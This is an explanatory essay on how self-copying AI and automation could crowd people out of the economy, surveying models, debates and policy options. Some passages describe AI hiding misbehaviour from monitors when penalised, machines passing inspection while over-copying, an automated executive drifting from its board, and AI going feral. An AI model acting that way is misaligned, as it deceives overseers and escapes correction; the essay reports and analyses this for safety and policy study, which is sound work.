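Real buyers would know something, and Ely and Szentes consider this the most relevant case. In their third version, buyers see a reading of how many copies a machine made, with an error of up to $a$ in either direction. An ordinary machine makes one copy, so any reading up to $1+a$ could come from an ordinary machine, and buyers treat it as one. Let $G(x)$ be the probability that the error is at most $x$. A machine that makes $h$ copies then passes as ordinary with probability $G(1+a-h)$. Even if people destroy all the copies of every machine that fails, the number of self-promoting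 machines grows in each generation by a factor of at least

$$h \cdot G(1+a-h)$$

For an ordinary machine this equals 1. If $h$ rises slightly above 1, the machine makes slightly more copies and fails only when the error is very close to its maximum. Ely and Szentes assume that errors become vanishingly rare near the maximum, so for a small enough change the extra copies outweigh the risk. The slope of the formula at $h=1$ is $1 - g(a)$, where $g$ is the density of the errors, and it is positive because $g(a)$ is zero.

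Suppose errors can be as large as 0.1, and their density falls in a straight line from its peak at zero to nothing at 0.1.

| Copies per machine | Chance of passing as ordinary | Growth factor per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 50% | 0.55 |
| 1.05 | 87.5% | 0.92 |
| 1.01 | 99.5% | 1.005 |
| 1.001 | 99.995% | 1.001 |

Buyers can eliminate the obvious variants, but subtle ones still spread. A machine that makes 1.01 copies just takes longer to have the same effect as one that makes 1.1. More precise readings don't prevent this, because some smaller deviation is always profitable. So unless transparency is perfect, people consume nothing in the only stable equilibrium.

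More precise readings do slow the growth greatly, though. If people destroy every suspicious copy, the fastest-growing variant in this example takes about 140 generations to double. With readings ten times as precise, it takes about 14,000 generations, which is 140,000 years for factory robots that last ten years but about 19 months for software agents that replace themselves every hour.

### What the result assumes

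The proof depends on how errors are distributed. If every error between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, a machine that makes 1.01 copies would fail 5% of the time. If people destroyed the copies that failed, its line would shrink by 4% a generation, and the proof wouldn't work. But owners may not want to destroy them, because a suspicious machine that sells for almost nothing still makes about one copy, which will very probably pass and sell at the full price. Somebody might therefore have to order the destruction, and the model has no regulator who could.

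The model also assumes that machines are never reprogrammed. The theorem holds at any level of precision short of perfection, but a modest amount of routine maintenance would overturn it. Suppose that in every generation firms wiped a random share $q$ of all machines and reinstalled the original software. The line of 1.1 machines would then grow by a factor of $1.1(1-q)$, which is less than 1 once $q$ is above 9%. Firms would not need to know which machines were faulty. If people also destroyed suspicious machines, wiping one machine in a hundred would be enough to stop every variant in the example with errors of up to 0.1.

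Exact self-copying is another strong assumption. Most software today is copied from a master version, so a fault in one installed copy disappears with that copy. The model becomes more relevant if AI systems help build the next master version, which Ely and Szentes mention as a present-day example of machines producing machines. A fault in the master would reach every copy, and reinstalling the software would not remove it.

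### Livestock or wild animals

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) makes a broader argument that doesn't depend on exact copying or a market in machines. Natural selection requires only three conditions, formulated by the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread more than others. AI systems meet all three because companies use different models, build new ones from old ones, and drop those that perform worse.

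Hendrycks calls an AI selfish if its behaviour helps it spread at people's expense, whether or not it intends to. Competition can make such AI common even if no one wants it. If one firm tells its agent never to break the law and another tells a similar agent not to get caught, the second agent has all the first agent's options plus illegal ones. It will therefore tend to earn more, and other firms will copy it. Human supervision costs money, so firms also have a reason to remove it after a few months without mistakes.

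In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich reply that Lewontin's conditions are too weak to predict selfishness, since dog breeding meets them too. For generations, people have killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding, and many breeds are now gentle and obedient. Whether selfishness evolves depends on who controls reproduction. So far, people decide which AI systems to develop, release and copy, and Boudry and Friederich expect them to weed out those that look selfish.

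Boudry and Friederich add that competition doesn't necessarily make a technology more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers, regulators and courts punish airlines whose planes crash. They concede that an army might want lethal AI, just as some breeders want fighting dogs. They also agree with Hendrycks that the danger would be grave if AI systems "went feral", copying themselves and competing for resources without human supervision.

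Hendrycks anticipated the comparison with breeding. He argues that in a competitive market, people choose the AI that keeps them in business, which may not be the one they would prefer. If every firm has to choose the most competitive system, calling the selection natural or artificial makes little difference.

The firms in Ely and Szentes's model resemble breeders because they decide which machines get electricity. The self-promoting machine spreads anyway because it looks ordinary. A breeder who knows nothing about genes can still see that a dog bites, and everyone hears about a plane crash, but nobody notices a machine making 1% too many copies. The comparison with livestock therefore offers only limited reassurance. The model is still unrealistic, though, because it lets machines do all the copying unsupervised, and few breeders would let their animals breed that way.

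Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) are more worried, both in *Reply to Boudry* and in the paper that began the exchange. They distinguish breeding by humans from open "ecosystems" in which no one sets the criteria. Their main objection to the comparison with livestock, quoted by Boudry in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, is that farmers select for things like milk or the size of corn, which don't help a cow or a corn plant escape, while developers select AI for intelligence, the advantage that lets people control other species. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also point out that anyone can copy and modify AI models whose developers have published them, so no single breeder is in charge.

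Boudry answers that selection by thousands of independent breeders is still breeding, and that chess programs became far better than people at chess without becoming harder to control. The chess comparison is the weaker argument, because a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent can make payments and run other software. Boudry's opponents see the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system in which coding agents rewrite their own code, as a step towards an ecosystem. He counts it as breeding because researchers chose the programming tests that largely decide which agents produce successors.

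Both sides accept that blind selection among self-copying AI would be dangerous, but they disagree about how close it is. In their reply, Müller and his co-authors invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This is a good argument for cheap precautions, but it doesn't settle how close the danger is or whether expensive precautions are worthwhile.

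### When helping people pays

Selection could also favour AI that benefits people. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models families of AI systems that share software and computers. Helping people uses up resources that a family could have used to copy itself. If the benefits reach people in general and make them better able to support every family, the helpful family's rivals share the benefits without giving up those resources.

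However, systems that share software can also fail together, and may then need people to restore them. If people mainly restore the systems that have helped them, helping people works like insurance against such failures.

For example, suppose that good and bad generations alternate. In a good one, a system that works only for itself leaves three copies, while a helpful one leaves one. In a bad one, they all fail, and people restore the helpful systems only. If a share $f$ of the family is helpful, the family grows over two generations by a factor of

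$$(3-2f)f$$

If people restore only the helpful systems, a family of AI systems with no helpers dies out, and one made up entirely of helpers stays the same size. A family grows fastest, by 12.5%, when three quarters of its members are helpers. But if people have trouble telling the systems apart and also restore more than 60% of the unhelpful ones, a family grows fastest with no helpers.

Lo and Zhao find two such limits in their model, one on how badly people can misdirect their help and one on how well AI can restore itself. Either may be crossed over time. People might stop checking which systems deserve help, because checking takes effort and benefits everyone, including those who don't check, and AI systems could learn to recover on their own. Even if some helpful behaviour persists, there may be too little of it for people to survive.

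Under their model's assumptions, AI can't drive humans to extinction if it can't restore itself at all, because a shrinking human population then leaves AI weaker after each failure. Boudry and Friederich's case for domestication could therefore hold as long as AI needs people to keep it running, but it is weaker for systems that can rent their own servers and repair their own code.

### Signs in the data

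The share of output that people consume can fall during any investment boom, so a fall alone wouldn't show that machines were crowding people out. Suppose the economy in the first example started with half a machine and built up to one. Consumption would drop from 0.83 to 0.33 in the generation that did the building, then rise to 1 and stay there. The warning sign would be that machines kept multiplying after consumption should have recovered, with each new machine adding less to output than was needed to replace it.

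Losses normally stop overinvestment. If companies build data centres that nobody wants to use, their shareholders lose money and the building stops. In Ely and Szentes's model, firms break even throughout, so overinvestment would not show up in their profits. Someone would have to check whether some lines of machines were becoming more common without being any more useful to their buyers.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, similarly propose that regulators use an "evolvability risk assessment", with measurable thresholds for when an AI system can evolve enough to justify controls. This would be more informative than a test of the AI's capabilities, since even a simple program can spread if it copies itself.

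Data centres' electricity use and investment in data centres are both growing quickly. The International Energy Agency (2025), in *Energy and AI*, estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total, and projected about 945 by 2030. At a constant growth rate, they would use roughly 545 in 2026. Investment has risen faster. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported capital spending of about $52 billion in 2024 and $91 billion in 2025, mostly on servers and data centres, and planned to spend about twice as much in 2026 as in 2025.

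These numbers are compatible with an economy that serves people well. Companies build data centres because they expect people, or businesses that sell to people, to pay for what the computers do. If they are wrong, they will lose money. High investment isn't necessarily a bad sign either, since half of all output goes into machines in the best state of the worked example. Electricity use is just as ambiguous. Lo and Zhao mention that OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 agents at once on a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. No one could tell from the electricity bill whether the answer will eventually help to design better aircraft or only better AI.

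Researchers could learn more by tracing the output of data centres to its final use. They would have to separate computing that ends in something people consume from computing that goes into building or running more AI, and then check whether the computing spent on AI leads to more computing for people some years later.

### Transparency, recalls and the power grid

Transparency tools are the most obvious control, and they are still useful despite Ely and Szentes's result. Better readings greatly slow self-promoting machines, even if they never stop them completely. Buyers in the model see only one reading for each machine, but a registry of which machine made which could let them combine readings from a whole line of machines. With errors of up to 0.1, as in the example above, one reading is typically off by about 0.04, while the average of a hundred independent readings would be off by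 only about 0.004. That would make a machine with 1.01 copies much easier to spot. For software agents, the registry could record how much computing power each agent uses to launch other agents and what it delivers to its customers.

Punishing machines that look bad can favour those that merely look innocent. Müller and his co-authors compare this to antibiotics, which favour resistant bacteria. Lo and Zhao similarly find that when people judge AI imperfectly, very strong penalties can favour systems that only appear to comply. They cite an experiment in which researchers penalised AI models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but hid it. Wiping and reinstalling machines at random partly avoids this problem, because looking innocent offers no protection, but a machine that could block the reinstallation would still have an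 advantage.

According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the original paper goes further and recommends that humans keep absolute and complete central control over the reproduction of AI systems. That would prevent the problem if it were possible, but people have already downloaded many models that no authority can recall. The arithmetic of random wiping suggests that partial control could be enough against machines that spread slowly. It would be much less useful against software that can copy itself thousands of times a day.

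Texas paused grid approvals in August 2026, and such a pause can hold up new data centres regardless of what their software does. But in Ely and Szentes's model, where electricity is the only thing that firms control, its supply is already fixed and consumption still falls to zero. With half as much electricity, the worked example would end with one and a half machines instead of three, and still no consumer goods. A limit on electricity also doesn't affect which machines spread, because the self-promoting ones gain on the others at the same rate whatever the total.

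A pause can still protect households and other businesses from competing with new data centres for power, a benefit the model leaves out. It also delays data centres that people would have found useful. Reserving some electricity for making consumer goods would address the problem more directly, but officials would then have to check what every large user made with its power and who the final consumers were.

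## What happens when people lose economic weight, and how they could keep it

People can lose their place in an economy without any self-copying machines. Most adults get their purchasing power from wages. If agents do their jobs for less money, these adults will still need food and medicine but will have little money to buy them.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes today's economy as mostly humans producing goods for other humans. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour for over a century. People can buy coffee mainly because somebody finds their work useful enough to pay for. This dependence on human work is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy that could do without it.

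### From lost wages to lost weight

Suppose an economy has a total income of 100. Workers earn 60, and the owners of land, buildings and machines get 40. Everyone spends what they get. (In reality, many people are both workers and owners.) The argument then runs as follows:

1. Agents become cheaper than people at more and more jobs, and firms that keep their staff lose business to firms that don't.
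2. Total income doubles to 200, but wages fall to 10. Owners get the other 190.
3. Firms no longer need workers as staff, and they can do without them as customers by selling to owners and to other firms. Strikes lose their force, and the state hardly needs workers' taxes.
4. Workers' economic weight, meaning their share of all spending, drops from 60% to 5%. The rest belongs to owners, or to machines with budgets of their own.
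5. Production follows the spending.

A government could break the chain at the fourth step. If it took 57 from the owners and gave it to the workers, the workers would have 67, which is 12% more than they started with. But their weight would still fall from 60% to about a third. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but have less and less influence over the economy.

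People may not stay comfortable, because some things are in fixed supply. If everyone spends the same fraction of their income on land, the workers in the example end up with a third of the land instead of 60%, even though they are richer. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy economy where entertainment might be nearly free, for example because machines outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

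### The ascended economy

Scott Alexander described an extreme version in his 2016 Slate Star Codex post *Ascended Economy?*. He imagined a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor believes in technology, its workers support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother buys one of the cars to drive her child to soccer practice.

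An algorithm then replaces the inventor, robots replace the workers, and software replaces the chief executive. Each change increases profits. An automated investment fund buys the company, which now makes batteries for trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. If this happened everywhere, the economy could keep building mines, roads and factories indefinitely, and show all the usual signs of growth, without benefiting anyone.

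Such an economy would need a loop that runs without human customers. In Alexander's example, one company turns steel into mining robots, another uses mining robots to produce steel, and the two could trade forever. He doubted that anyone would set up such a loop on purpose, since the first companies have to sell to humans, and later ones sell to companies that do. He also thought that humans would remain "stockholders of last resort", but added "(is this right?)". The loop could still arise by accident, or a hundred layers of companies could separate a mine from its final customers, with each layer getting the next one's needs slightly wrong.

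A reply, *Mises Defeats the Robot Overlords* (2016), points out that the loop needs iron ore, so if humans own the mines, robots can't multiply without human approval. But a mine owner might gladly approve if the robots pay well. In the earlier example of electricity and chips, whoever owned the electricity earned 60 a day from the machine that left everyone else without appliances. Similarly, the mine owner would be paid for the ore, but property rights don't guarantee that other people could still afford steel.

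### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a similar scenario driven by competition. Companies adopt software that helps managers and soon replaces them. Companies that automate more can negotiate faster, so the others have to follow. Automated firms in mining, construction and manufacturing start trading mostly with each other, until this "production web" can run without any outside input.

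The early stages look like good news. Workers leave with generous retirement packages, and goods become very cheap, so nobody can prove in court that the companies are doing harm. In one version, governments demand more detailed reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries have to do the same or fall behind. In the end the web uses up the farmland, drinking water and even oxygen that people need but machines don't.

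Critch tells several versions of the story, and all end the same way. Engineers might lose their jobs before managers, or banks might automate themselves instead of being bypassed. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and it may be easier to change the whole group's plan than to hold back one member. On this view, shutting down one company or fixing one AI system would achieve little, because a competitor would take its place. Changing the outcome would require reducing the competitive pressure.

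The stories are only thought experiments, and they assume that firms nearly always make the most efficient change available. Real companies can stay inefficient for years, and customers sometimes punish them for automating.

### Would shareholders allow it?

Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what their users want, raised the main objection in the discussion under the post. He asked why a firm would spend its money against its shareholders' interests if every firm's AI serves its shareholders. A loyal firm would also automate, trade with other automated firms and invest heavily, but it would eventually pay the proceeds to its shareholders. Competition can explain why firms produce and save so much, but it doesn't determine what people do with the returns.

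One answer is that owners who spend on themselves lose ground to those who reinvest everything. Christiano replied that this happens very slowly. Imagine that most of the world reinvests 99% of its returns while you reinvest 95% and live on the rest. If wealth grows in proportion to the share reinvested, then by the time theirs has grown 10,000-fold, yours has grown by a factor of

$$10{,}000^{0.95/0.99} \approx 6{,}900$$

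Your share of the world would be about a third smaller, though Christiano put the loss at about half. Either way, you would be thousands of times richer in absolute terms, and a tiny part of that wealth would pay for food and clean air.

Critch agreed that supporting humans would cost very little in the long run, but he worried about the period before that, when firms are racing. In his account, an automated chief executive starts by checking its decisions with the board. The checks slow the company down, so the board tells the executive to skip more and more of them, even after the executive warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely. Every board would like the others to stop, but they fail to agree. Each company gradually moves further from its owners' wishes, through steps that each make sense given what the other companies are doing.

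Christiano didn't accept that such an executive was loyal. To him, a system that keeps its board satisfied from day to day while moving further from what the board really wants is a standard example of a misaligned AI. The disagreement is therefore partly about words, but the substantive question is whether making each agent loyal would be enough, as Christiano thinks, or whether firms would give up some of that loyalty to keep up with competitors. Another participant agreed with Christiano, arguing that loyal AI advisers would warn the leading governments of a coming disaster, and that those few governments could force everyone to slow down.

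Christiano's objection is convincing for people who own shares, because an economy whose machines obey their shareholders would be unlikely to starve those shareholders by accident. It does not apply to people who own nothing. In the United States, the poorer half of households owns about 1% of all corporate shares, according to the Federal Reserve. If wages disappeared, even firms that fully obeyed their shareholders would serve the other half, and above all the richest tenth.

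Even owners may eventually lose their position. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's argument that England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a strong position but still lost power to entrepreneurs. The aristocrats stayed rich for a long time, though, which fits Christiano's arithmetic quite well.

### Firms that automate more than they would like

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows why firms may automate jobs even when that means laying off their own customers. In the paper's model, several identical firms each decide what share of their jobs to automate. The following example uses the values from one of the paper's charts, multiplied by 100.

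In an example with seven firms, a worker costs 100 and an AI that does the same job costs 30, so a firm saves 70 by automating the job. The worker finds other income for 30 of the lost 100 and has 70 less. Half of that would have gone to the seven firms, so together they lose 35 in sales. The loss is spread evenly, so the firm that automated the job loses only 5. That firm gains 65, while all seven together gain 35.

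Jobs also become harder to automate as a firm automates more of them. If the extra cost rises steadily from 0 for the first job to 100 for the last, each firm stops after automating 65% of its jobs, where the extra cost equals its private gain. The firms would do best as a group if each stopped at 35%.

| | No automation | Best for the firms jointly | What the firms choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs automated | 0% | 35% | 65% |
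| Change in profit per job | 0 | +6.1 | +1.6 |
| Workers' income per job | 100 | 75.5 | 54.5 |

Every firm can see this coming, but it still pays each of them to automate 65% of its jobs whatever the others do, while a monopolist would stop at 35%. More competition makes the problem worse, since with a hundred firms each would lose only 0.35 for every job it automated. Lower wages make automation less attractive, but they stop it completely only once a worker costs almost as little as the AI, and by then workers have hardly any money to spend.

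The model overstates the loss because it measures money rather than goods. In the basic version, the firms make the same amount of goods however much they automate, and the price falls until everything sells, so customers save what the firms lose in revenue. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas let AI raise output, they acknowledge that their welfare measure understates what people can consume. The model also leaves out central banks, which try to offset a general fall in spending.

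However, the distribution of goods does change. Workers spend less while outside buyers spend as much as before, so workers get a smaller share of the same output. The same shift in economic weight happens here, even though total production never falls.

### When the state needs its citizens less

Voters could respond by taxing the owners and sharing out the money. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that voters could rely on this, since governments have looked after their citizens partly because they needed them to pay taxes, fight in armies and staff offices. A state that needs educated workers has a reason to build schools, and one that might face a mutiny has a reason to limit how badly it treats people. If AI provides the revenue and does the work of soldiers and officials, these reasons weaken.

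The closest existing parallel is the rentier state, which lives off oil or other natural resources and so has less need to bargain with its taxpayers. Redistribution could make things worse, because people would live on payments from a state that no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden from the economy to politics.

The losses could also reinforce each other. Companies that profit from automation can spend the profits on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades. If people get most of their news and advice from AI systems, whoever controls those systems can influence what voters ask for and what shoppers want. If regulation weakens as a result, automation and profits increase further.

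None of this is inevitable. Retired people do little paid work and live largely on public pensions, yet in most democracies they are among the groups politicians least want to offend. But the workers who pay for those pensions expect to draw them one day, an advantage that a whole population without jobs would lack. Political scientists also disagree about rentier states. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found in 2011 that relying on oil and minerals didn't generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

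### Wages and jobs so far

US workers' share of income has fallen. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' figure for businesses outside farming was above 60% for most of the second half of the twentieth century, but below 54% in late 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. (Kulveit and colleagues' long-run figure of 60% of GDP is a different measure.) Most of the fall came before 2012, long before anyone used language models at work, so AI can explain at most a small part of it.

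Kulveit and colleagues describe consumer spending as fairly stable at around 70% of GDP, so the money that workers lost seems to have gone mostly to other people, such as shareholders and pensioners, rather than to machines.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point to layoffs. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary. Over 100,000 technology workers lost their jobs in 2025, and employers cited AI as a main reason in more than half of the cases. Employers may find it easier to cite AI than to admit that they hired too many people.

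Payroll records are better evidence, and so far they show harm only to young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI. In August 2025, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported a 13% relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in these jobs. Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found no widespread displacement of workers overall, but employment among these young workers was 19% below that of their peers.

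Steady wages today wouldn't refute the argument either. *Gradual Disempowerment* includes a simplified projection, inspired by simulations by Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise at first, while people are still needed for the tasks that AI can't do, then collapse shortly before automation is complete. Labour's share of income would be a better early warning than wages, since it can fall while wages are still rising.

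### What cash transfers can do

The most direct way to restore purchasing power is to give people money. The best test of how production responds took place in rural Kenya, where Egger and colleagues studied a charity's one-time payments of about $1,000 to more than 10,500 poor households in an area of 653 villages. In the villages that received money, the payments exceeded 15% of the local economy's annual output.

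Recipients spent more, and local firms sold more to them. Prices rose by only about 0.1% on average. Each dollar given raised local income by about $2.50, partly because households that had received nothing also earned and spent more. Production responded strongly to the extra purchasing power, probably because many local firms had spare capacity and could serve more customers without expanding.

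The research group OpenResearch gave 1,000 low-income people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, and gave 2,000 others $50 a month for comparison. According to the first results, published in 2024, recipients spent about $310 a month more than the comparison group, especially on food, rent and transport. They worked a little over an hour less per week, and their income excluding the payments was about $1,500 a year lower.

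Money doesn't meet every need, though. In another American trial, Baby's First Years, 1,000 low-income mothers received either $333 or $20 a month from their child's birth. After four years, the children whose mothers got the larger payments did no better than the others on the main measures of language, thinking and behaviour.

Much of the debate about these trials is over whether people who get free money stop working. In an economy with few jobs, that would matter much less than other questions, which researchers can't answer with these trials.

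One question is who would pay. The money in Kenya came from foreign donors, and the money in Texas and Illinois came from private and public funders whose budgets didn't depend on the recipients. Paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost around $3.2 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of GDP. Employees together currently earn about five times that much, so payments on this scale would replace only a fifth of their income.

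The effect of payments also depends on where the money goes after people spend it. Kenyan households that got no payment still benefited, because neighbours who received payments hired them or bought from them. If machines did the work, that income would go to the machines' owners, and everyone else would benefit much less.

Prices might also behave differently. Spare capacity kept them stable in Kenya, but a fully automated economy could already be using all of its electricity. In the earlier example, a machine's bids raised the price of an appliance from 8, when people were the only buyers, to 12. A payment of 40 a day would then buy three and a third appliances instead of five. A fixed payment therefore loses value when machines start to compete for the same inputs.

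### A share in the machines

A payment that rises with machines' profits would hold its value better. Alexander suggested that governments or charities might give each citizen a few shares in the automated economy. A public fund could also own the shares and pay everyone a dividend.

In the example with a total income of 200, owners receive 190. A fund that owned 30% of the capital would receive 57, the same amount that left workers slightly richer than before. If owners' income then doubled, the fund's dividend would double too, whether machines had become more productive or were bidding up the price of electricity. In the second case, people would at least get part of the higher price back.

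It takes time to build such a fund. If the state took 1% of all privately held shares each year, the fund would need about 36 years to own 30%. At 5% a year it would need seven, but the owners would fight much harder against it. A fund that starts only after wages have collapsed would come too late for many people. The state would also have to stop firms from keeping all their profits, since shares in a company that never pays anything out don't buy groceries. (The fund could sell some shares instead, but then its stake would shrink.)

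Alaska has run a small version of this since 1982. Its Permanent Fund invests part of the state's oil revenue and pays nearly every resident a yearly dividend, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted combination of similar states. They found no drop in overall employment, but the share of people working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. This is stronger evidence than a three-year trial because the dividend reaches everybody and people expect it to continue. But the dividend is far too small to live on, and most adults in Alaska also have wages.

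The dividend also shows how much such payments depend on politics. In 2016, when low oil prices had caused a state budget deficit, Alaska's governor vetoed about half of the money for it, so each resident got $1,022 instead of about $2,050. The state's supreme court upheld the veto the following year, and politicians have argued over the amount ever since. Still, no government has dared to abolish the dividend in more than forty years.

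Giving people the shares directly would protect them from a vote like that, but people could then sell their shares. When Russia handed out privatisation vouchers in 1992, many people sold theirs for very little, and a small group of buyers ended up with much of the country's industry. Shares that pay a dividend but can't be sold would avoid this, although an owner who needed an expensive operation might resent the rule.

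Firms are unlikely to share ownership voluntarily. In the model by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, a firm that gives its workers a dollar of profit gets back only about 7 cents in extra sales. Even a law requiring firms to give all profits to their workers would reduce automation only from 65% to about 61% in the example above. The law would still greatly increase workers' purchasing power, which is a separate goal from slowing automation.

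### Taxes on profits, automation and computing

Transfers and funds both need revenue. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare taxes by whether they stop firms from automating too much. A tax on profits does not stop them. A firm that keeps 80% of its profit makes the same choice as one that keeps all of it, because whatever gives the highest profit before tax also gives the highest profit after it. A basic income doesn't either, because it raises every firm's sales by the same amount whether or not the firm automates.

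A tax on each automated job works. The right rate is the loss that a firm imposes on other firms, which is 30 in the example. The firm then saves 70, pays 30 in tax and loses 5 in sales, so it gains 35 and stops automating at 35%. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax of this kind fully corrects the problem.

That conclusion answers a narrower question than whether people can buy what they need. The paper says that a basic income would raise living standards, and that its result doesn't cover every version of the policy. The automation tax raises 10.5 per original job, less than half of the 24.5 that workers have lost. A tax on profits that pays for a large transfer could help people without wages far more, even if it didn't prevent any layoffs.

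An automation tax is hard to apply to new companies. Tax officials could use payroll and purchasing records to estimate how many jobs an old firm has automated, but a firm that has used agents from the beginning never had those jobs. Officials would have to guess how many people it would have employed without them.

Computing is easier to measure, because the operators of large data centres know how much they sell. But a tax on it would fall equally on a hospital that analyses scans and on a machine that buys chips to make more machines, and it would encourage companies to move their computing abroad. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to try to escape any rule that sacrifices economic value. The more value it sacrifices, the more they gain by evading it, and countries that adopt it alone may lose influence to those that don't. Kulveit and colleagues therefore call for international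 coordination and regard most limits on AI's influence as stopgaps.

### Limits on what machines can own

Taxes and funds work only if the machines' income belongs to somebody a state can tax. Alexander worried about companies that nobody owns, such as a ride-hailing app that takes payment in cryptocurrency and rents its own computing power. A government could arrest the programmer, but the app would keep running. Kulveit and colleagues list restricting AI ownership of assets as one possible remedy.

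Software generally can't own property under current law, but an agent that holds the password to a digital wallet can spend what is in it, whoever the legal owner is. A useful rule would therefore have to cover control as well as ownership. It could require every wallet and company to have a named person who receives the profits, pays the taxes and can shut the agent down. Payment companies could enforce this for ordinary money, but enforcing it for blockchain payments would be harder.

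A rule like that would stop the machine that bought chips with its own money, because the machine would no longer have any. It wouldn't stop a rich person from telling an agent to buy the same chips, or from leaving a fortune to a foundation with a single purpose, such as Alexander's example of an automated charity that funds mathematics forever. He thought a few of these would be harmless, since each would influence the economy only in proportion to its money. That is true while they are small, but a foundation that reinvests nearly everything, never dies and has no heirs to support could slowly outgrow families, who have to spend money on food.

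## Designing markets that give weight to needs

Dividends, taxes and ownership rules change who has money to spend. Another approach is to change what the market rewards, so that agents and firms profit from meeting needs even when the people in need are poor. Economists call this mechanism design, which means choosing rules that lead self-interested participants to produce the outcome the designer wants.

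### An auction with equal budgets

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined shipwreck survivors dividing up an uninhabited island. Everyone gets the same number of clamshells and uses them to bid for land, animals and other resources. He considered the division fair if it passes the envy test, meaning that nobody would rather have someone else's purchases than their own.

Tomašev and colleagues want to apply this idea to agents by giving each user's agent an equal budget in the agents' own currency, to spend on shared resources such as computing power, datasets or a place at the front of a queue. In the earlier medicine example, the man in danger lost because he had only 20. If he and the woman in mild discomfort each had 60, he would still offer everything, while she would probably save most of hers for something else.

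Suppose Ana and Ben each have 100 credits and can bid on two items, X and Y. The higher bidder wins each item and pays the losing bid. Unspent credits keep their value for later auctions.

| | Value of X | Value of Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70 | 30 |
| Ben | 40 | 60 |

If both agents bid these values, Ana gets X for 40 and Ben gets Y for 30. Ana then has an item worth 70 to her and 60 credits, a total of 130. Ben has an item worth 60 to him and 70 credits, also 130. Each would value the other's item and credits at 100, so neither envies the other.

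Now suppose Ben has a weaker agent, which underestimates how much he wants Y and bids 25 for it. Ana gets both items for 65 and keeps 35 credits. Her items and remaining credits would be worth 40 + 60 + 35 = 135 to Ben, who has only his original 100 credits, so he envies her even though they started with equal budgets.

The rules of this auction protect Ben quite well. Because the winner pays the losing bid, an agent can't do better here than to bid honestly, so Ben's agent only had to know what he wanted and didn't have to guess Ana's bid. Skill matters more in a long series of auctions, since an agent has to judge when to save its credits. Tomašev and colleagues concede that more capable agents may bid more effectively or get more use out of what they win. Giving everyone the same bidding agent would help, although it might still understand some users better than others.

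People could also cheat by registering ten agents to collect ten budgets. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest requiring proof that each budget belongs to a different person. One existing system, BrightID, checks a person's connections to people it has already verified, and another, Worldcoin, scans irises. The credits would also have to be hard to buy with dollars, or rich people would soon have more of them. People who have no agent, or don't want one, would need another way to take part.

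Even a perfect auction of this kind gives everyone equal purchasing power regardless of their needs. Someone who has to spend 80 of their 100 credits on dialysis has only 20 left for everything else. Dworkin proposed compensating people who fall ill by the amount of insurance the average person would have bought if nobody had known who would fall ill. Somebody would have to estimate that amount.

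### Food banks that bid for food

Feeding America, a network of food banks in the United States, has run a market like this since 2005. Before that, it offered each truckload of donated food to the food bank at the head of a queue, which often had plenty of that food already. Now food banks bid for truckloads with "shares", a currency that can't buy anything else. A food bank gets more shares if more poor people live in its area.

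Food banks used the system in different ways, according to Canice Prendergast, an economist who helped design it. Those with generous local donors could save up for a few expensive loads such as cereal, while others bought large amounts of cheaper food. An official who wanted to copy this result would have had to know what every food bank in the country had in stock.

The designers also worried about unequal bidders, so they let small food banks borrow shares and ask Feeding America's staff to bid for them. This is easier to arrange for a few hundred charities with a common purpose than for millions of agents whose suppliers compete with one another. But the example shows that prices can reveal what people want in a market where purchasing power is based on need.

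### Paying for results

In a mission economy, a public body sets a goal, such as halving the deaths from a disease, and pays whoever helps reach it. Tomašev and colleagues think agents could pursue such goals on an unprecedented scale. They suggest giving agents a clear mission may be easier than aligning them with everything people value. The payment would have to pass along the chain of agents, so that an agent that supplied a useful dataset would get a share even if another delivered the final result.

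The best evidence on paying for results comes from a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2007, five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for an advance market commitment, a promise to pay extra for a vaccine if companies supply it to poor countries at a capped price. At the time, pneumococcus was killing more than 700,000 children under five in developing countries every year, according to an estimate cited in NBER's *Price Guarantee Spurred Vaccine Development for Poor Nations*.

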